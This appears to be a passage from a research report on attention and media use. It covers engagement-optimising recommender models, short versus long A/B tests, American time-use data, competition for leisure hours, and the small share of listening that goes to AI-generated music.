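An ordinary one-week test would have made Google's cut in ads look like a mistake, because it would have recorded most of the lost clicks and little of the recovery. If halving the ads lost 30% of clicks on the first day (an invented figure), people would have to become 43% more likely to click before Google broke even.

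Users grew tired of ads and the search engine showed them fewer, which supports the sceptic's case. But few people visit a search engine for the ads, so removing them makes it more pleasant to use. The experiments give no evidence that a company would gain by holding back the content people do come for.

### What the system is told to maximise

Engineers have to give a recommender system a measurable goal, and Saig and Rosenfeld's example of a user shows how much the choice of goal matters. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine a platform whose operators want to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

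In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. The reflective side gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. The impulsive side takes the next item with probability *p*, whether or not the reflective side has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content. Every item also costs the user one unit of value, for the time they could have spent elsewhere. On average, a visit then has these results:

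items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

value per visit = (*v* − 1)/(1 − *q*) − *p*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 1.5. The user wants ten videos and gets a value of 5 from them. The user then watches *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted videos, each of which reduces that value by 1. As the platform makes its content more moreish, visits get longer and the user gets less value from them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves the user with a value of exactly zero. In this example, that setting produces five unwanted videos in a visit of 15. Past that point the user foresees a loss and stops visiting, so engagement rises steadily with moreishness and then drops to zero. In this report's earlier terms, *h\** is ten videos and *L* is 15.

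They also tried a version with gradual satiation, in which each video is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The user's reflective side then wants to stop at a specific video, but the impulsive side can still keep the user watching past it.

The model treats visiting as all or nothing, but people can also come less often. Suppose, as an invented addition, that the user makes ten visits a month plus one more for each unit of value that a visit gives. The best setting then depends on what the platform counts:

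| What the platform maximises | Unwanted videos per visit | Value per visit | Visits a month | Videos a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 0 | 5 | 15 | 150 |
| Videos watched over the month | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 156 |
| Length of each visit | 5 | 0 | 10 | 150 |
| Chance that the user takes the next video | More than 5 | Below 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that maximises the next click has no built-in stopping point, because its objective doesn't account for users leaving. Optimising over a longer period serves users better, but the platform that maximises monthly viewing still halves the value of each visit to get users to watch 4% more videos, which no user would choose.

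Maximising visits matches the user's interest only because of the assumption that people return more often when they get more out of their visits. That assumption fails for a person who returns out of craving, but a platform tuned to yearly retention would still count that person as a success.

Moreish content is often more enjoyable too, so longer visits can go with happier users, but only up to a point. A platform can't tell from visit length alone whether it has passed that point, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting other data as well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), written after a workshop that included staff from seven platforms, similarly concludes that non-engagement signals have unrealised potential but are hard to use at scale.

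### Short tests and slow effects

Companies say they care about long-term effects, but they seldom run experiments long enough to measure them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and large platforms run more than 10,000 a year. When a social media company changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If that effect follows a curve like the one Google found for ads, a seven-day test captures only about 15% of the final effect.

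A change might make each user stay 0.3% longer from the first day but eventually drive away 0.5% of daily users. After a week, total time would be up by about 0.2%, and the company would launch the change. Within a year, total time would be down by 0.2%.

The specialists thought that such reversals were rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they make better stories. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. This is weaker evidence about results after a year, and Sigerson and colleagues note that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce.

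Several of the exceptions they list involve content that attracts people without satisfying them. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer safeguards against clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more posts shown to them, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group. In another YouTube test, a more varied home page increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the effect grew over more than four months, as expected if variety lets viewers recover from satiation.

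These cases support the sceptic in one respect. People did tire of the crudest bait, and a company that waited long enough could see it. But people watched more after YouTube demoted bad videos, so planning for the longer term improved the mix of videos and also increased viewing time.

A long test can also mislead if it measures only the remaining users. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a change can look good at first and neutral later while the company loses value because some users have left. Their method, developed at Huawei, estimates that loss from a short experiment.

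Other engineers now try to train systems on retention. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that this is hard because return visits are infrequent, come late and have many causes. The researchers instead looked for early signs that a barely active user would become a regular. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content were good predictors, while the relationship reversed for several shallow signals once the researchers adjusted for how much each user had been shown. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. Ranking for items that people would return to increased clicks on revisited items by about 1%.

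*SWIM* (2026) describes a new way of ordering videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app with more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it. In a seven-day test, time in the app rose by 0.351%, or about 25 seconds a day for each user, and a measure of retention over the following week rose by 0.048%. Gains in time spent tend to be of this size or smaller. Twenty such gains would add 7%, or nearly nine minutes a day, if none of them wore off or overlapped, which is optimistic.

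Meta claims much larger effects. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that AI recommendations were increasing engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*. Video time on Instagram was more than 30% higher than a year earlier, though ranking may not account for all of that. Meta reported these figures to investors without publishing its method, and some of the time may have come from rival apps. The figures still suggest that better selection was increasing use faster than satiation was reducing it.

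Meta made a similar claim of stronger engagement and more targeted recommendations when it reported its third-quarter 2026 results, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. In August it had agreed to limit how much children and teenagers use its apps, as part of a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health rather than in response to anything its ranking systems had measured.

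## How much time people have, and how much media now takes

When a platform improves its recommendations and gains a few extra minutes a day from its users, those minutes replace time they would have spent on something else. The sceptic expects the available time to run out. How tight this limit is depends on how much free time people have and on whether media can also take time from sleep and work.

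### Where the 24 hours go

A time budget always balances:

24 hours = sleep + paid work + leisure + everything else

Leisure can therefore grow only if something else shrinks. The most detailed American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), in which interviewers phone people and go through the previous day activity by activity. If someone did two things at once, the interviewer records only the main one, so the activities never overlap. In 2025, Americans aged 15 and over averaged 9.03 hours of sleep a day and 5.16 hours of leisure and sport, including 2.61 hours of television. Paid work averaged only 3.32 hours because the figures include weekends and retired people.

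Interviewers first ran the survey in 2003, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004) gives the results from that year:

| Activity | Hours a day, 2003 | Hours a day, 2025 | Change in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 8.57 | 9.03 | +28 |
| Leisure and sport | 5.11 | 5.16 | +3 |
| Paid work, including commuting | 3.69 | 3.32 | −22 |
| Housework, cooking, repairs | 1.83 | 1.99 | +10 |
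| Eating and drinking | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Care and help for others | 0.84 | 0.64 | −12 |
| Shopping and services | 0.81 | 0.69 | −7 |
| Everything else | 1.94 | 1.95 | +1 |

Smartphones, streaming and social media feeds all arrived between those two years, yet average leisure grew by only three minutes. ABC7 News' *Survey* reported 5 hours 22 minutes for 2012, up nine minutes in a year, when a slow economic recovery had left many people short of work. Leisure rose by 32 minutes in 2020, during the pandemic, and was back to about 5 hours 4 minutes by 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* summary page.

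The 2025 figure is a little less reliable than the others. A government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks in the autumn, and the sample was about 6,100 people, compared with 21,000 in 2003.

Free time has shrunk a little for most Americans since 2003. The average has held steady because older people have far more leisure than others and the population has aged. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average hours per day spent in selected leisure and sports activities*, people aged 35 to 44 had 3.80 hours of leisure a day in 2024, 24 minutes less than the same age group in 2003. Those aged 15 to 24 had 26 minutes less, and those over 65 had 13 minutes less. Only people aged 55 to 64 had slightly more.

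### A steady total with a changing mix

Television has remained the largest use of leisure time, at 2.57 hours a day in 2003 and 2.61 in 2025, although it reached 2.83 in 2012, near its peak. What people watch has changed a lot. Streaming services accounted for 48.6% of American viewing on television sets in May 2026, and YouTube alone for 13.8%, according to figures from the ratings company Nielsen reported by PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade site.

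The time Americans spend socializing fell from 47 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2025, a drop of about a quarter. The share who socialized at all on a given day fell from 40% to 30%. Time spent playing games or using a computer for leisure, which includes social media, rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025. Among people aged 15 to 19, it was an hour and a half.

This is what one would expect if total leisure were limited but its mix of activities could change. The limit did not keep social time from falling, though the diaries can't show that screens caused the loss, because each person kept a diary for only one day.

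### Signs of a plateau

The Financial Times analysis that encouraged Cowen reported a fall in one category of media, social platforms. According to the Irish Times (2025), which reprinted it, the figures came from surveys by the research company GWI of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. In the developed world, people aged 16 and over spent an average of 2 hours 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost 10% less than in 2022. Use rose and then fell smoothly over more than a decade, so the end of pandemic lockdowns does not explain the drop. North America was the exception, with use still rising and 15% higher than in Europe by 2024.

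PQ Media, a firm that estimates time spent with all kinds of media, thought total media use had stopped growing. MediaPost's *Time Spent With Media Reaches 'Saturation,' Declines First Time Since Great Recession* (2025) reports PQ's estimate that people worldwide spent 57.2 hours a week with media in 2024, 11% more than in 2019, and its forecast of 57.0 hours for 2025. For the United States, PQ expected a 1.8% fall, to 79.6 hours a week. PQ thought growth had stopped because most people in rich countries who would buy a phone or tablet had already bought one.

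These were forecasts from April 2025, not measurements. PQ also attributed part of the fall to expected inflation and weaker spending, and predicted a recovery in 2026, a year with elections in many countries, the Winter Olympics and the football World Cup. PQ therefore described a pause that events could end, which is a weaker claim than the sceptic's claim of a natural limit.

### Signs of growth

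More recent figures, however, show an increase. Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026), which also draws on GWI's surveys, puts the typical internet user's time on social media and online video at 19 hours 18 minutes a week, or about 2 hours 45 minutes a day, up 3.8% in a year. The increase is consistent with the previous edition's figure of 18 hours 36 minutes a week, as reported in *İnternette geçirilen süre şaşırttı* on the Turkish news site Habertürk.

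Comparing different editions of DataReportal's *Digital* reports can mislead, and *Digital 2026* warns readers against it. Habertürk reports that TikTok users spent 97 minutes a day on the app in August 2025, and Meltwater reports 115 minutes a year later. *Digital 2027 Global Overview Report* (Kemp, 2026) notes that these figures are not comparable because the firm supplying the app data changed its method in between.

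In Britain, surveys differ on whether social media use has peaked. *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?* (2025), a post by the media agency the7stars, compares the result from GWI, which asks people about their habits, with TouchPoints, whose participants fill in a diary for a week. TouchPoints recorded a rise in social media time from 1.29 to 1.54 hours a day in one year. People over 55 were still increasing their use, with no sign of levelling off.

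The largest figure comes from EMARKETER, a firm that produces forecasts for advertisers. Cramer-Flood (2026), in *US Time Spent With Media H2 2026 Update*, predicts that American adults will spend a record 13 hours 26 minutes a day with media this year, including 16 minutes with generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. People who use these tools average 32 minutes a day, according to EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026), which implies that about half of adults use them. EMARKETER concludes that AI added screen time without reducing the use of other media.

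That conclusion needs care because EMARKETER's analysts count overlapping media separately, so they can add a new activity to the total without subtracting anything. They also describe the AI minutes as largely writing, coding and research on laptops and desktops, some of which must be paid work or study. Those minutes may replace time in a word processor or search engine rather than leisure time. However, Meltwater's figures show that time spent on the web fell by 11.2% in 24 months as people moved to apps and AI services. AI use may explain some of that fall, but nobody has followed individuals closely enough to say how much.

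EMARKETER's forecast for 2026 has also probably risen faster than people's media use. In December 2025, *US Adults Will Spend 12:55 a Day With Media in 2026* (2025) put the figure at 12 hours 55 minutes. The new figure is 31 minutes higher. The later edition was the first to forecast AI use separately, so part of the rise may be time that EMARKETER had not counted before. The rest reflects stronger streaming and a slower decline of traditional television than its analysts had expected.

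### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once one sets out what each figure covers:

| Source | Hours and minutes a day | What it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025 | 5:10 of leisure, 2:37 of it television | Main activity only, from one-day diaries, US, age 15 and over | Flat since 2003 |
| The Irish Times, end of 2024 | 2:20 | Social media, from survey answers, developed countries | Down almost 10% since 2022 |
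| Meltwater, 2026 | 2:45 | Social media plus online video, internet users worldwide | Up 3.8% in a year |
| the7stars, 2025 | 1:32 | Social media, from week-long diaries, UK | Up nearly 20% in a year |
| S&P Global's *Social media in the US is still driven by a generational divide* (2025) | 2:24 | Social media, from survey answers, US adults online | Down from 2:42 in 2023 |
| MediaPost, 2025 | 11:22 | All media, forecast, overlaps counted twice, US | Down 1.8% |
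| Cramer-Flood, 2026 | 13:26 | All media, forecast, overlaps counted twice, US adults | Record high |

The Financial Times and Meltwater figures are compatible. The Financial Times figures cover social media up to 2024, while Meltwater's also include online video and run to 2026. Someone who replaces twenty minutes of Facebook with twenty-five minutes of YouTube would lower the first figure and raise the second. The broader category is more relevant to superstimuli, since a video feed holds attention in much the same way whether or not it counts as social media.

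The diary total and EMARKETER's total differ mostly because they count time differently. EMARKETER counts an hour spent on a phone while watching television as an hour of phone use and an hour of television. The diary would count it as one hour of whichever activity the person named as the main one. The diary also leaves out media that accompany another activity, such as a podcast during a run or the radio on the drive to work, and it counts screen time at work as work.

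Americans are awake for about 15 hours a day. If their 13 hours 26 minutes of media never overlapped with anything else, they would have about an hour and a half left for working, cooking, washing, eating and talking to one another. In the diaries, the activities that are plainly media are video (157 minutes), games (24), reading (16) and leisure computing (13), which total three and a half hours, about a quarter of EMARKETER's figure. Most of the media time EMARKETER counts must therefore be on a second screen or in the background of other activities.

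Averages also hide differences between age groups. In the S&P Global survey of 2,500 American internet users, the average reported time on social media fell from 2.7 hours a day in early 2023 to 2.4 in September 2025, but among Generation Z adults, the oldest of whom are now in their late twenties, it rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. This fits the pattern of most people cutting back while the heaviest users increase their use. The GWI analysis instead found that young people had cut back most, although it treated North America as an exception.

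The two S&P Global averages are consistent only if everyone else cut back a good deal. If a fifth of the respondents belonged to Generation Z, the others' average must have fallen by nearly a quarter, from about 2.25 hours to about 1.7. Yet the accompanying article describes the decline among older generations as slight. The group itself had also changed, since two more years' worth of young people had turned 18.

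The figure of 5.1 hours is hard to take literally. Americans aged 20 to 24 had only 4.67 hours of total leisure a day in 2025. In the 2024 diaries, people aged 15 to 24 spent 16 minutes a day on leisure computing other than games, which includes most social media in the survey. Young people may do most of their scrolling during lessons, work, meals and television, when the diary does not count it. They may also overestimate how long they spend. Ed Papazian of the research firm Media Dynamics, commenting on the MediaPost article, recalled that American radio diaries showed nearly three hours of listening a day for years, until electronic meters replaced them and the figure fell by 30%.

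For its 2026 report, Gallup asked social media users in 97 countries how long they spent on it, according to a summary in HealthStat.gr's *Social media και συναισθηματική υγεία* (2026). In the median country, 19% of users aged 15 to 29 reported five hours or more a day, against 6% of those over 50. If young Americans averaged five hours, they would be quite unlike most of their peers elsewhere.

In South Africa, Uganda and a few other countries, however, about three in ten users were heavy users, reporting at least five hours, while in Germany and Poland the share was 5% or less. Differences in working hours and sleep are probably too small to explain this gap, so people's available time seems to allow a wide range of use. Gallup also asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. American heavy users gave ratings about 0.3 points lower than moderate users, but there was no significant difference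 in Germany or Britain. These are correlations, and the lower American ratings may arise because unhappy people scroll more.

### Second screens

People have limited attention as well as limited time. A person can have two screens on at once but cannot fully follow both. EMARKETER advises advertisers to assume that viewers are looking at a second or third screen and to make messages that people can understand at a glance.

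Researchers disagree about how much of the doubled time anyone attends to. Papazian guessed that people use two media at once only about 10% of the time, and doubted that they take in both when they do. He put attentive use at five to six hours a day, half of PQ's total. Leo Kivijarv of PQ replied that his firm does account for multitasking, which has grown since smartphones appeared. Neither gave data in that exchange. Measurements of advertisements suggest a large loss of attention. PPC Land reports that TVision, which tracks whether viewers face the screen, found that people were attentive for nine of the 24 minutes of advertising in a day's video. The share is probably higher for programmes.

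In the sceptic's argument, second screens raise the limit on hours of media use but not the limit on attention. If people could use media only in their free time, and only one at a time, the internal limit *L* would be about five hours a day. Because they can also use a phone at work and a second screen at home, it is closer to the fifteen hours they are awake. A worried parent and a sceptic could therefore both be right about a teenager who is exposed to media nearly all day but pays close attention to it for a few hours.

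A product can do harm without taking a person's full attention. An app that interrupts dinner every few minutes takes little time, and a time-use diary would still record the whole meal as eating and drinking.

### Does media take time from sleep?

In the American diaries, average sleep rose from 8.57 hours a day in 2003 to 8.73 in 2012 and 9.03 in 2025. Working from home may have helped, since people who skip the commute can get up later. The share of employed people who worked at home for at least part of a working day rose from 19% in 2003 to 35% in 2025. *The role of shifted television viewing on earlier bedtimes in the streaming era*, a study of the same diaries from 2003 to 2019, examines how far people switching off the television sooner in the evening could account for their earlier bedtimes.

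The diaries probably overstate sleep. Their sleep category includes naps and time spent lying awake, and someone who uses a phone in bed from eleven to midnight may tell the interviewer that they went to bed at eleven. Such misreporting would grow as phones spread, so it could explain some of the increase in recorded sleep.

Other evidence suggests that media can cut into sleep for particular groups. In the US government's regular survey of high-school students, the share who slept less than eight hours on school nights rose from 69% in 2009 to 77% in 2021. Many things besides media changed for teenagers in those years, but a study of German households comes closer to isolating the cause. In *Broadband internet, digital temptations, and sleep* (2018), Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella relied on the layout of old telephone networks, which had nothing to do with anyone's sleeping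 habits but made fast internet available in some places before others. People with fast internet slept about 25 minutes less a night, and the effect came from those who had to get up for work or family.

That result complicates the time limit. People with no fixed start to the morning can stay up late with a screen and sleep in. Having an early shift does not stop people from watching late, so they lose sleep and feel the effects the next day.

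### Does media take time from work?

Free time can also grow when people do less paid work. In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2017), the economists Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils, Kerwin Kofi Charles and Erik Hurst asked whether better video games had led young American men to work less. Since 2000, men aged 21 to 30 had cut their working hours more than older men had. Time diaries showed that they had also shifted much of their leisure to games and other recreational computing.

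Causation could run either way, since a man who loses his job has more time to play, and a man with better games may look less hard for a job. The economists separated these effects by treating leisure activities like goods in a household budget. When families get richer, they spend proportionally more on some goods, called luxuries. Similarly, people with more free time increase some activities proportionally more than others. The economists used differences between American states in how much free time had grown to estimate how much extra gaming would follow from extra free time alone.

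Gaming was a luxury for young men in this sense, but it had risen by more than their extra free time could explain. The researchers attributed the excess to improvements in the games and used its size to estimate how much more attractive leisure had become. They estimated that this would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3%, or between 38% and 79% of the gap between the declines in working hours for younger and older men.

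This is some of the best evidence that improving a product can increase the time people have for it. However, the calculation attributes the whole unexplained rise in gaming to technology. If young men also played more because their friends did, or because gaming had become more respectable for adults, the calculation would wrongly count that as an improvement in the games. The researchers also found that young men's reported happiness rose over the period, while older men's fell. Working less to play more is therefore not clearly overshoot, though it may look different to a man of forty with little work experience.

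More recent diaries are consistent with a lasting change. Men aged 25 to 34 did 5.95 hours of paid work a day in 2003 and 4.96 in 2025, a fall of 59 minutes, while men aged 35 to 44 worked slightly more than before. The younger men's leisure rose by 26 minutes and their sleep and other personal care by 41. At the rate that Aguiar and his colleagues estimated, games would explain five to eleven minutes of the fall. This is only a rough guide because they studied a different age group and period, but most of the fall probably has other causes. The 2025 sample for a single age group of men is also small.

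### If people worked less

A large fall in paid work, whatever its cause, would expand leisure far more than better games have. In the 2003 diaries, employed adults averaged 5.72 hours of paid work and 4.20 hours of leisure a day over the whole week. Adults without jobs did almost no paid work and had 6.76 hours of leisure. So 5.55 fewer hours of work went with 2.56 more hours of leisure, an estimated 28 minutes for each hour. Another 13 minutes of the hour went to housework and nine to sleep and personal care. The young men's figures from 2003 to 2025 give nearly the same share for leisure, with 26 more minutes of leisure for 59 fewer minutes of work.

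If automation halved the average American's paid work, from 3.32 hours a day to 1.66, leisure would rise by about 46 minutes, to just under six hours. People without jobs in 2003 included many pensioners and parents at home, who may use spare time differently from people who lose their jobs to automation. Someone who has lost their income might spend the time looking for work or finding ways to save money.

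How much of any new free time would go to screens seems to depend on whether other people are free too. Americans have 113 more minutes of leisure on weekends and holidays than on weekdays, and they spend half of the extra time watching television and a quarter socializing. People over 65 have over three hours more leisure a day than people aged 35 to 44, but about three-quarters of the difference is television, and they spend no more time socializing. In 2020, people had more free time but were avoiding one another. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports activities increased by 32 minutes* (2021) reports that they spent 19 more minutes on television, ten more on games and computing, and seven fewer socializing in person.

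## Competition within a fixed number of hours

Americans have had about five hours of leisure a day for two decades, while the number of things competing for that time has multiplied. In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He suggested that his friends calculate the full cost of their newspaper by adding the value of the time they spent reading it to its price.

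On this view, media companies compete for people's limited leisure hours much as shops compete for a household's fixed income, and the limit gives neither a reason to stop competing.

### Five apps and 300 minutes

Suppose a person has 300 minutes of leisure a day and divides them among five apps in proportion to how appealing each one is:

minutes on an app = 300 × (its appeal) / (the five appeals added together)

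If the apps are equally appealing, each gets an hour. Here is what happens when some of them become 10% more appealing:

| Who improves | Minutes on app A | Minutes on each other app |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| Only A | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Everyone except A | 55.6 | 61.1 |
| Everyone | 60 | 60 |

Each app does better by improving, whatever its rivals do, so they all improve and end up where they began. This is Yudkowsky's argument about game studios, with the total number of hours held constant. If people had spare hours, an app could grow by filling them without taking time from its rivals. Once those hours are full, an app that doesn't improve loses time to those that do.

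The reward for improving also depends on the number of rivals. A company that already had all 300 minutes would gain no time from a better product. With two equal apps, the one that improves by 10% gains 4.8% more time. With five it gains 7.8%, and with a hundred it gains 9.9%. A cap on hours therefore removes the incentive to escalate only when one company has no rivals.

Economists often model such races as lottery contests, in which each competitor's chance of the prize equals its share of the total spending. Let *V* be what all 300 minutes are worth to advertisers in a year, and *n* the number of equal rivals. Each rival does best by spending *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², so together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. Two rivals together spend half of *V*, and five spend 80%. The number of hours affects their spending only through *V*. If people had a tenth less leisure, the companies would spend a tenth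 less each year, but the improvements would still add up.

Some uses of leisure have nobody working to improve them. Suppose one of the five options is an evening with friends, which stays the same while the four apps become 10% more appealing every year. After ten years, time with friends falls from 60 minutes a day to 26, while each app gets 68 minutes and the total stays at 300.

This model makes escalation look more mechanical than it is, since people keep old friends and old habits for reasons that have little to do with how appealing they are on a given evening. It also does not show whether the improvements are bad, since five novelists competing for the same reader would produce the same table.

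### Faster turnover

Competition for limited attention seems to have sped up popular culture. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) studied about 43 billion tweets from 2013 to 2016 and listed the 50 most used hashtags in every hour, which gives 438,000 places a year. In 2013, 25,031 different hashtags filled those places, and each stayed on the list for an average of 17.5 hours. In 2016, 36,703 hashtags filled them, for an average of 11.9 hours each.

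The most popular hashtags came to reach their peak sooner and fall away faster, but their peaks did not get higher. To compare Twitter with other media, the researchers measured relative gains, the increase from one period to the next divided by the starting level. These gains had grown in a century of phrases from books, four decades of American cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions. They had hardly grown in citations of physics papers or visits to Wikipedia articles, and the researchers suggest that popularity has less influence on how people use these sources.

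Their explanation is a model in which topics compete like species for food. A topic grows because people imitate one another, shrinks as they get bored with it, and loses ground to other topics. Let *r*ₚ be the rate at which people produce content, *r*꜀ the rate at which they consume it, and *K* the capacity of the audience. For a topic on its own, the model gives

peak popularity = *K* × *r*ₚ / (2*r*꜀)

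total attention over the topic's life = 2*K* / *r*꜀

If people produce and consume twice as fast, a topic's peak attention stays the same, but the topic gets half as much attention in total before it is exhausted. The full model, with 300 competing topics, matched the Twitter data closely when the researchers raised a single rate for both production and consumption. Over the same years, the weekly number of tweets with top hashtags rose from two million to four million.

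Boredom ended every craze and no craze grew bigger than earlier ones, which a sceptic can read as evidence of a limit. But in the model, faster boredom makes room for the next topic sooner, as the pessimist's account of habituation predicts. The data are counts of what large groups did, so they aren't evidence that individuals find it harder to concentrate. The Twitter series covers only four years on one platform, and the cinema figures may partly reflect studios' efforts to fill seats on the opening weekend.

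### When quality survives

Faster turnover would matter less if audiences kept choosing the better items. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026) modelled when this would happen in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*. Each provider makes one item, chooses whether to pay extra to make it good, and earns the same amount per view either way. Each viewer has time for only a fraction *σ* of the *m* items on offer, and can either spend effort searching for the good ones or watch at random. Over time, providers and viewers each drift towards whichever of their strategies has the higher payoff.

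If good items are rare, a searcher finds few of them. If they are everywhere, random viewers find them too. Searching therefore pays best in between, where its advantage over random viewing is

*mσ*(1 − *σ*) × (extra benefit of a good item)

When this value is less than the search cost, nobody searches, good work earns nothing extra, and quality collapses from any starting point. In one example there are 20 items and time for ten, so the formula gives five times the extra benefit of a good item. If that extra benefit is 1 and the search cost is 10, the value is 5 and quality disappears. Paying providers more per view would not prevent this, because the condition does not depend on their pay.

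In another example, the extra benefit is 3 and searching lowers a viewer's payoff by 2. The advantage can then reach 15. By the researchers' formulas, about 93% of providers make good items, although fewer than 4% of viewers search for them. This small share of viewers is enough because a good item costs only two units more to make and each view earns one, so a provider needs only two extra views to cover the difference.

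In an intermediate case, every viewer searches but providers earn too little for all of them to make good work. This case collapses unless the market starts with many selective viewers and many good providers. Even in the healthiest case, a market that starts with almost no selective viewers and almost no good work stays that way.

In this model, a large increase in new items does not by itself cause collapse. If viewers still watch ten items but choose from 1,000 instead of 20, the advantage of searching can reach 9.9 times the extra benefit, rather than five times. This assumes that searching 1,000 items is no harder than searching 20, which is unlikely without help. Chujyo and colleagues therefore recommend labels and better search tools.

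The model is probably too optimistic about audiences, because its poor items have no special appeal. Its passive viewers choose at random, whereas a real feed shows passive viewers whatever has held other people's attention longest. A superstimulus would get more than a random share of their views, and a handful of selective viewers might then not be enough to make good work worth producing.

### The falling cost of making things

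Production costs used to limit how many works could compete for people's time. A radio play about a single village, for example, would not be made because its audience was too small to pay for it. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI slop is spreading mainly because people collectively want more content than humans can supply, and AI reduces the cost of supplying it almost to zero.

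Cheaper production makes niche material viable with a smaller audience. If each view earns a penny, a video that costs £500 to make needs 50,000 views to break even, while one that costs 5p needs five. Both costs are invented, and the expense of running the Sora app suggests that the cost of making video has further to fall than that of text or music. Kommers and colleagues also observe that content need not be especially good when it costs so little to make or find.

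Cheap production also helps escalation by letting a maker try more versions and keep the best. If the appeal of different versions follows a bell curve, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a thousand 3.2, and the best of a million 4.9. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before, so cheaper production alone gives diminishing returns.

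Someone also has to find the best clip. Showing a million clips to a hundred viewers each, for half a minute, would take more than 800,000 hours of viewing. Attention, the resource Simon described as scarce, therefore limits the search even when production is free. Large platforms can do much of this testing because their users watch the clips as they scroll, and software that accurately predicted viewers' reactions would remove the need for most of the remaining viewing.

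Easily produced content is not necessarily bad for people. Kommers and colleagues recall that the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's paintings as kitsch in 1939, and that Americans now treasure both. If AI gives someone exactly the odd programme they had always wanted, they benefit from the extra supply. But the extra supply still removes a limit on escalation, and makers who want to hold attention can use the same tools.

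### Many AI songs, few listeners

Sceptics can reply that more supply does not create more demand. Music is the best place to check because streaming services publish figures for both supply and demand. Deezer, a French streaming service that detects AI-made tracks, received about 10,000 such tracks a day in January 2025 and 75,000 a day by April 2026, according to Ta Nea's *Τα μισά νέα τραγούδια έχουν δημιουργηθεί από Α.Ι* (2026). By October the figure was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

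Listening to AI music has not grown as much as its supply. AI tracks account for between 1% and 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning that bots played the songs. If 85% are also fraudulent in 2026, real listening to AI music is between about 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

Other services report similar numbers. Apple Music said in April that more than a third of the tracks it received were entirely AI-made, but that they accounted for less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider. At Qobuz, a smaller service for audio enthusiasts, AI music accounts for 0.38% of streams, and more than a third of the AI albums have never been played, according to TechRadar's *No, AI music isn't taking over the world*. The Ankler compares the pattern with the rise and fall of the Sora app.

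Part of the gap between uploads and listening arises because the upload figure covers only one day's new songs, while streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of well-loved songs. Even a good new track therefore starts with a tiny share. Many of the uploads were also never meant for listeners. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that several services pay artists according to their share of all streams, so a fraudster can upload thousands of songs, have bots play them and collect a little money from each. Such uploads are weak evidence about what happens when companies make AI songs that they want people to hear.

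Streaming services also limit the reach of AI music. When Deezer detects an AI track, it removes the track from its recommendations, and it did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026), Spotify announced in August that it would do the same for what it calls AI Personas, artist profiles whose names or images appear to be AI-generated. That rule does not cover a human singer who uses AI to write songs, because it concerns who the artist claims to be. The low share on Deezer therefore reflects an external limit as well as listeners' tastes, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributes.

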